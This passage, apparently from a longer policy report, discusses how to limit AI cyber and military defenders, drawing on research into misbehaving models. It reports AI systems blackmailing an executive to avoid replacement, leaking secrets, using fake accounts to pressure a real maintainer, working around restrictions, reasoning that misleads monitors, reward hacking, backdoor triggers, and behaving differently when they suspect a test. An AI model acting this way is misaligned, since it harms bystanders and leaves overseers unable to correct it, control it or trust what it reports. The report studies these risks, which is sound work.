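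Both batteries had the right goal, which was to shoot down enemy missiles. But the first case shows how little a human check adds when the person sees only the computer's conclusion and has a minute to think. A misaligned defender could exploit this without disobeying anyone, by describing a target it had chosen as a threat and letting a person press the button. The Defense Science Board recommended involving operators more, which requires time, better information from other sources, or both.

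### Who sets the limits

In 2026 the US defence department and Anthropic fought in court over who decides what a military AI may do. Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, was willing for Claude to help the armed forces but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that kill without human involvement. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), the Pentagon demanded "every lawful use" instead.

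Amodei argued in February that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he said such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He also argued that AI surveillance could assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a full picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for either purpose, and that a private company should not dictate how the military operates.

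Speed also came up in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Washington Post reported that a Pentagon official had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile headed for the United States. According to a defence official, Amodei answered that they could call him and work it out. Anthropic said this was false and that it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. Whichever account is right, nobody seems to have thought a phone call was a sensible safeguard when a missile was already on its way.

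At the end of February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that it said also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Anthropic sued.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic. She concluded that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the supply chain risk label was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her ruling let the Pentagon choose another supplier but not punish Anthropic by telling military contractors to avoid unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Then on 25 September a federal appeals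 court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic from military contracts (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*).

A supplier's terms are therefore a weak limit on a defender's authority. They bind a government only while it wants that supplier's model more than it wants the forbidden use, and even Lin's ruling left the customer free to stop buying. Terms that allow "every lawful use" leave the limits to the law, but the main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy that the department can rewrite. That policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It already allows for speed by making approval easier for weapons, roughly like Patriot, that protect a base or a ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as people supervise them.

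### Limits and what they cost

The NCSC suggests judging an automated defence by its reach, its impact, how critical the affected systems are, how predictable it is and whether people can reverse it. The hospital example shows why reversibility matters so much. Immediately isolating one computer, instead of cutting the whole network, costs £20,000, while waiting for a person costs about £200,000 on average, even when the attack is slow. A defender can take cheap, reversible steps without asking, and its owners can correct any errors afterwards.

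Defenders can undo actions such as blocking a site, suspending an account or disconnecting a machine, but not wiping a disk or breaking into a foreign server. Using only reversible actions can weaken protection, because a partial response may leave the intruder somewhere to hide, and an attacker who knows that blocks lapse after an hour can wait. Some steps that seem reversible also turn out to be hard to undo. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update, but customers still had to repair many crashed machines by hand. Shahriar and colleagues describe a system that rehearses each change on a replica of the network before making it on the real one. This catches some mistakes but takes time, and it needs an accurate replica.

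**Narrow permissions** give an agent access to only what its task requires. The NCSC's interim guidance recommends giving every agent a separate identity and using passwords that expire as soon as is practical. Ordinary software can enforce the limits, so they don't depend on the model behaving well. One such system, Progent, blocked every attack in its tests. The drawback is that when an intruder moves from a supplier's network to a hospital's, the defending agent can't follow, and somebody has to hand the case over. It is also easy to make permissions too broad. An agent allowed to reset any password can log in as the chief administrator, so in practice it can do everything.

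**Expiry dates** would make emergency powers lapse unless a person renewed them. This would stop a defender from keeping powers it no longer needs, but only if someone is willing to refuse renewal. The Patriot Act, the US surveillance law passed after the September 2001 attacks, set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent the following March. The people deciding whether to renew an AI defender's powers would probably rely mainly on the AI itself for evidence about whether the emergency was over. An attacker could also strip the defender of its emergency powers by blocking their renewal.

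Requiring human approval hurts defence most when attacks are fast, and attackers who expect a person to check can also send a flood of false alarms first. Owners can recover some of the speed by deciding in advance what the AI may do. A hospital might let the AI disconnect the billing department from the network whenever it sees fit, disconnect the wards only if two independent sensors agree, and never disconnect intensive care. Such rules allow a fast response while limiting the AI's authority, but an attacker who learned them would go in through intensive care.

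For the gravest steps, though, requiring approval may slow a defender less than talk of machine speed implies. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours to break through AISI's hardest practice network. If a defender needed about that long to break into a hostile server abroad, giving officials an hour to consider the evidence would add less than 7% to the time. But some grave steps, such as disconnecting a power company, work instantly. For these, the owners have to choose between a delay that an attacker could use and an authority that a misaligned defender could use. They can make the choice easier by preparing the power company to run for a few days without outside connections, so that disconnecting it by mistake would not be a disaster.

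## Does a protective purpose make an AI safer?

Every limit on an AI defender's authority reduces the protection it can provide, so its owners would gain a lot if they could trust it with fewer limits. Its protective job may seem to justify that trust, because people wouldn't expect a system trained and told to keep hospitals running to turn on them. No national AI defender exists for researchers to study, but by late 2026 they knew a good deal about what AI models do when they meet an obstacle in a harmless assignment.

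### Unrelated goals and overbroad missions

An AI defender can have the wrong goals either because its training gave it goals unrelated to protection or because it interprets its protective mission more broadly than its owners intended.

Engineers would probably build a defender from a general model already trained on many other tasks. According to CNAS, a growing share of AI progress since late 2024 has come from rewarding models for completing tasks such as fixing a program. This kind of training makes reward hacking more likely, so the model might already have a habit of getting work marked as finished by any means. Extra training on simulated attacks might not remove the habit, in which case the defender would protect its network only as long as doing so earned a high score.

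An AI that aims only to protect could also do terrible things. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article against dropping safety rules to win the AI race, Abiri (2025) imagines a cyber defence AI that launches pre-emptive attacks on any system it considers potentially hostile, and a deterrence AI that mistakes ambiguous signals for threats and escalates faster than people can follow. Abiri also cites a Stanford policy brief on simulated crises in which language models sometimes chose a full nuclear attack in order to de-escalate.

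A mission to stop attacks can lead an AI to strike first. Suppose a defender notices a thousand unfamiliar foreign servers, each with a 1% chance of preparing an attack that would do £50 million of damage. Disabling one prevents £500,000 of damage on average. If the mission counts only damage to the networks under protection, the defender should disable all thousand, although about 990 are innocent. If the mission also counts £1 million of harm for each innocent server disabled, each strike does 0.99 × £1 million = £990,000 of harm on average, and the defender should leave the servers alone. Both missions are meant to protect, but the owners left the harm to innocent servers out of the first.

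Owners can rewrite a mission that overlooks some harm if they notice the omission in time. Rewriting won't help if the system's real goal is unrelated to the mission, because the system follows the mission only while doing so serves that goal. Owners may struggle to tell which problem they have. A defender that disables harmless servers might be overprotective, or it might have learned that disabling servers raises its score.

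A protective mission can also provide excuses for bad conduct that other missions can't. An AI that schedules buses has no excuse for reading a minister's messages or breaking into a foreign server, but a defender could describe either as part of its job. The defender would have a reason to object to its own replacement too, since the network would be exposed while its owners installed the new system.

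### Errors that point the same way

Armies have long experience with unreliable machines and have learned to test them thoroughly, but CNAS thinks this experience prepares them poorly for misaligned ones. An unreliable system may be able to correct its own mistakes, whereas a misaligned one is more likely to take a series of steps that all serve the wrong objective and to resist correction. For example, an imperfect logistics program wastes some fuel and trucks, while a misaligned one could leave the whole supply system vulnerable by consistently optimising for the wrong thing.

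Judging a defender by its error rate is misleading. Two network defenders might each make 50 bad decisions in every 1,000. One disconnects printers at random, while the other's mistakes all preserve its own access. An audit that only counted errors would give them the same score.

CNAS also warns of quiet power-seeking, in which a model saves passwords or arranges lasting access to outside systems so that it can act later. Inspectors might notice an office assistant doing this, but it could be harder to spot in a defensive AI, which handles passwords and maintains access to many machines as part of its normal work.

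CNAS argues that misalignment may be more likely in military work. Wars produce situations unlike anything in training, and enemies deliberately create more of them. Models also learn from a large body of fiction in which military AI turns on its operators, and there is some evidence that such stories influence behaviour. Developers mostly try to make models helpful, honest and harmless, but a military system must also use secrecy, deception and force when authorised, without learning to use them at other times. CNAS adds that researchers have done little work on whether military settings make models misbehave more, so this part of its argument rests mostly on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

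### An email assistant with a harmless goal

For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 leading models the role of Alex, an AI that oversaw email at a fictional company. Alex could read everyone's messages and send its own without approval. In most versions of the experiment, its main goal was to serve American interests, and nobody asked it to harm anyone.

In an early demonstration with Claude Sonnet 3.6, this goal first led the model to head off a security threat to the company. Then the model read that the board wanted a more global outlook, and that the new chief technology officer was about to replace the model with a system that had one. It learned from another email that he was having an affair. With seven minutes left before the replacement, it sent him a message hinting that it knew about the affair, under the subject line "Critical National Security Implications".

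Anthropic then ran a text version of the story 100 times with each model.

| Share of runs in which the model tried blackmail | Models |
|---|---|
| 95–96% | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 79–87% | Claude Sonnet 3.6, Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 |
| 51–67% | GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 3 |
| 9–15% | GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3.5, Qwen3 |
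| 0% | Llama 4 Maverick (12% after a small change to the instructions) |

In these runs, the company's plans conflicted with the model's goal and the company planned to replace the model. Anthropic also tested each factor alone. To remove the conflict, it gave the model no goal and described the replacement as a better system with the same priorities. To remove the threat of replacement, it kept the American goal and the company's change of direction but made clear that nobody would replace the model. Either factor alone was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models. When Anthropic removed both, none of the models misbehaved.

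A national defender would routinely face both situations. Its owners would want to replace it whenever a better model came out, and a new government might change its mission. The runs with no assigned goal suggest that some models resist replacement without being told to. In the runs with no threat, a harmless goal was enough to make models act against their employer. In a second scenario, closer to defence work, the model worked for a military contractor, and some models leaked secret blueprints to a competitor that asked for them.

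Anthropic designed these scenarios to make harm tempting. Colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, the chief executive and the rest of the board couldn't be reached, and his likely successors shared his views. Blackmail therefore looked like the only option that would work, and Anthropic found that models generally preferred ethical methods when they had some. CNAS accepts that critics have reasonably called the scenarios unrealistic, but replies that misbehaviour in a contrived test still limits what developers can promise about less contrived ones. That seems right, because the 96% rate shows that safety training of that period hadn't ruled out blackmail, even though it can't be used to estimate how often a government's defender would blackmail anyone.

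The models may also have been playing along with an obvious fiction. Anthropic tested this by having Claude decide whether the situation was real or a test before it acted. Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real, the opposite of what would be expected if it were playing along.

### A real person in a practice exercise

In 2025, Anthropic knew of no model that had behaved like this in a real deployment. A year later, AISI caught a model deceiving a real person, although it happened during a test.

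On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides who is communicating. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI then reviewed 122 runs of one hacking exercise. In 10 of them, it found a total of 19 actions by AI agents against real people or organisations on the internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

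The exercise was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real, unrelated open-source project. It created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

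AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally block risky hacking. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it also hadn't explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. The Record reported that the institute accepted its choices had "to some degree" made the behaviour possible. A careful government would give an AI defender clearer rules, but it might well have to allow internet access too.

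Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", so it might have mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue while another program imitated the internet. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer.

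With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, yet even with all 16 it attacked in every run. Of the six other models compared, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would do harm.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have that file too. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of such invalid arguments, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. They admit that their evidence about the cause is indirect and that they had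 to rely on the model's written reasoning and answers.

Like the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face for the answers to a test, Mythos 5 seems to have been trying only to complete an exercise. That is less frightening than a desire for power, but it would be a poor quality in a defender. An exercise ends when the model finds the data, but protecting a country never ends, so a defender that would do almost anything to finish the job would never have a reason to stop. Where Mythos 5 reasoned that "this person is simulated", such a defender might reason that "this server is hostile".

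The bad arguments could also mislead the people or programs that watch the defender. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in an earlier incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed similar behaviour because the model's reasoning appeared to justify it. A monitor that reads a defender's explanations would have the same problem, and would usually have less information than the defender about whether a server was hostile.

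Anthropic had already examined four incidents of its own, all from hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the real internet. Its error in those cases was therefore more excusable than Mythos 5's in the replays.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported a wider range of unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and the company's internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune reported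 that the police were unhappy that it had taken two months for anyone to detect the tip and tell them.

None of these actions came close to a takeover, but they show that a model can overstep its limits without hostile goals or much capability, and that its owners may take weeks to find out.

### What an instruction can do

The easiest way to give a system a protective purpose is to write one in its instructions. This takes one sentence, which the owners can change the same day. But in Anthropic's email experiments, models often did things they had been directly told not to do, so a written purpose may not be reliable.

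More encouragingly, when Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary that told Mythos 5 outright not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs instead of all of them. The 16 pieces of information about the person it would harm had not prevented any attacks. With so few runs, the true rate of disobedience could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The researchers also point out that owners would usually put such a rule in the system's main instructions, where the system might be more likely to follow it.

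"Protect the nation's networks" is a much weaker instruction than "do not attack this person". It names an aim and leaves the system to choose the means, so it does little to prevent an overbroad reading. A prohibition covers the act it names, but its author has to think of that act beforehand, and probably nobody at AISI had imagined an agent creating fake people to pester a programmer.

A prohibition also depends on the AI's judgement of when it applies. Suppose a government forbids its defensive AI to attack civilian computers. If the AI reasons as Mythos 5 did, it could conclude from flimsy evidence that a hospital's server belongs to the enemy and attack it, treating the attack as permitted. Ordinary software could prevent this by blocking every connection to a list of hospital addresses, as long as the list was accurate.

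Instructions are worth writing carefully, and the evidence suggests that specific bans work much better than statements of purpose or of who might get hurt. But neither kind of instruction justifies giving a defensive AI powers that would be disastrous if it ignored its instructions.

### What training can do

Developers can also try to train a protective purpose into a system, so that it acts protectively in situations its instructions don't mention. Some of the best evidence that this can work comes from newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with an authorised target, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

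| Model | Share of runs with an attempted attack on an outsider | Main reason models gave when they held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
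| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult, and it might attack if doing so were easier. OpenAI's newer models attacked more than GPT-5.5 did. Among Anthropic's models, the attack rate rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, then fell sharply in later models. Capability alone therefore doesn't determine how a model behaves.

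Even a low attack rate matters if a system often faces situations in which it might attack. A defender that attacked outsiders at the same rate as Mythos 5.1 and faced 1,000 such situations a year would attack about three times a year.

The improvement in Claude may also be smaller than it looks. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the later Claude models did so much more often. A model that suspects such a test tends not to attack, so AISI can't tell how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of testing explains the improvement. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave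 differently on the real internet.

This awareness has already affected how models behave in tests. CNAS describes alignment tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the previous model. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) gives more direct evidence that training can instil something like a purpose. The researchers tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas. Training one model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test almost to zero, even though giving advice is quite unlike acting in a dilemma. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account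 of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases much like the test improved the score on that test but made no difference in separate audits.

This suggests that training a defensive AI on the situations its owners expect would mostly teach it to pass their exercises. Teaching it why a guard shouldn't attack bystanders might help in situations nobody had foreseen. But fictional dilemmas differ from real enemy attacks, and the researchers tested the method on models less capable than a national defender would be.

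Another finding described by CNAS suggests that how a model interprets an act can matter as much as the act itself. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training went on to misbehave more in other ways, including deception and sabotage. When researchers told the models during training that this kind of cheating was acceptable, they still cheated but their general behaviour didn't get worse, presumably because they hadn't learned to think of themselves as rule-breakers. A government might use the same approach to train a defender to hack or deceive as authorised work, without making it dishonest towards its own side. But that would go far beyond programming tasks, and a defender that broke the rules only when it considered itself authorised would still need good judgement about who could authorise what.

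Other evidence is less favourable. In the same research on cheating, ordinary safety training produced models that behaved well on questions like those in the training but badly on other tasks. In another Anthropic experiment, researchers trained models to misbehave when they saw a particular trigger. The models passed standard safety tests and kept the hidden behaviour through further safety training. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

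Mythos 5's answers fit that description. The model recognised the harm when asked about it directly but ignored the same harm in the middle of a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over better to answering questions than to difficult, many-step work, though they can't confirm this without knowing how Anthropic trained it. If they're right, an AI defender could give excellent answers about protecting civilians in an interview and still behave badly during an attack, because responding to an attack is the kind of long, difficult task where training seems to fail.

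The evidence therefore supports teaching a defender the reasons for its limits as well as the limits themselves. Such training can make bad goals less likely, and so lower *p* in the earlier comparison of a weak and a strong defender, but the evidence doesn't establish a value for *p*. Blackmail rates and attack rates measure how often a model misbehaves in situations designed to tempt it, and a model that never misbehaves in them may have recognised the test.

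None of these experiments compared a protective purpose with another kind by giving the same model the same temptations and changing only its mission. Researchers could run that experiment cheaply with existing models. A defensive mission might make the models more careful, or it might give them a better excuse for giving in to temptation.

Owners can prepare for the worse case before they know the result. CNAS recommends exercises that assume a model is working against its operators. A team of people gets the access the model would have, such as permission to send email or change code, and looks for ways to do harm without setting off alarms. CNAS also advises agencies to buy from at least two independent developers, so they can use one company's model to check another's. It warns them not to punish developers whose models openly reason about deceiving people, because the developers might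 respond by training the models to hide that reasoning.
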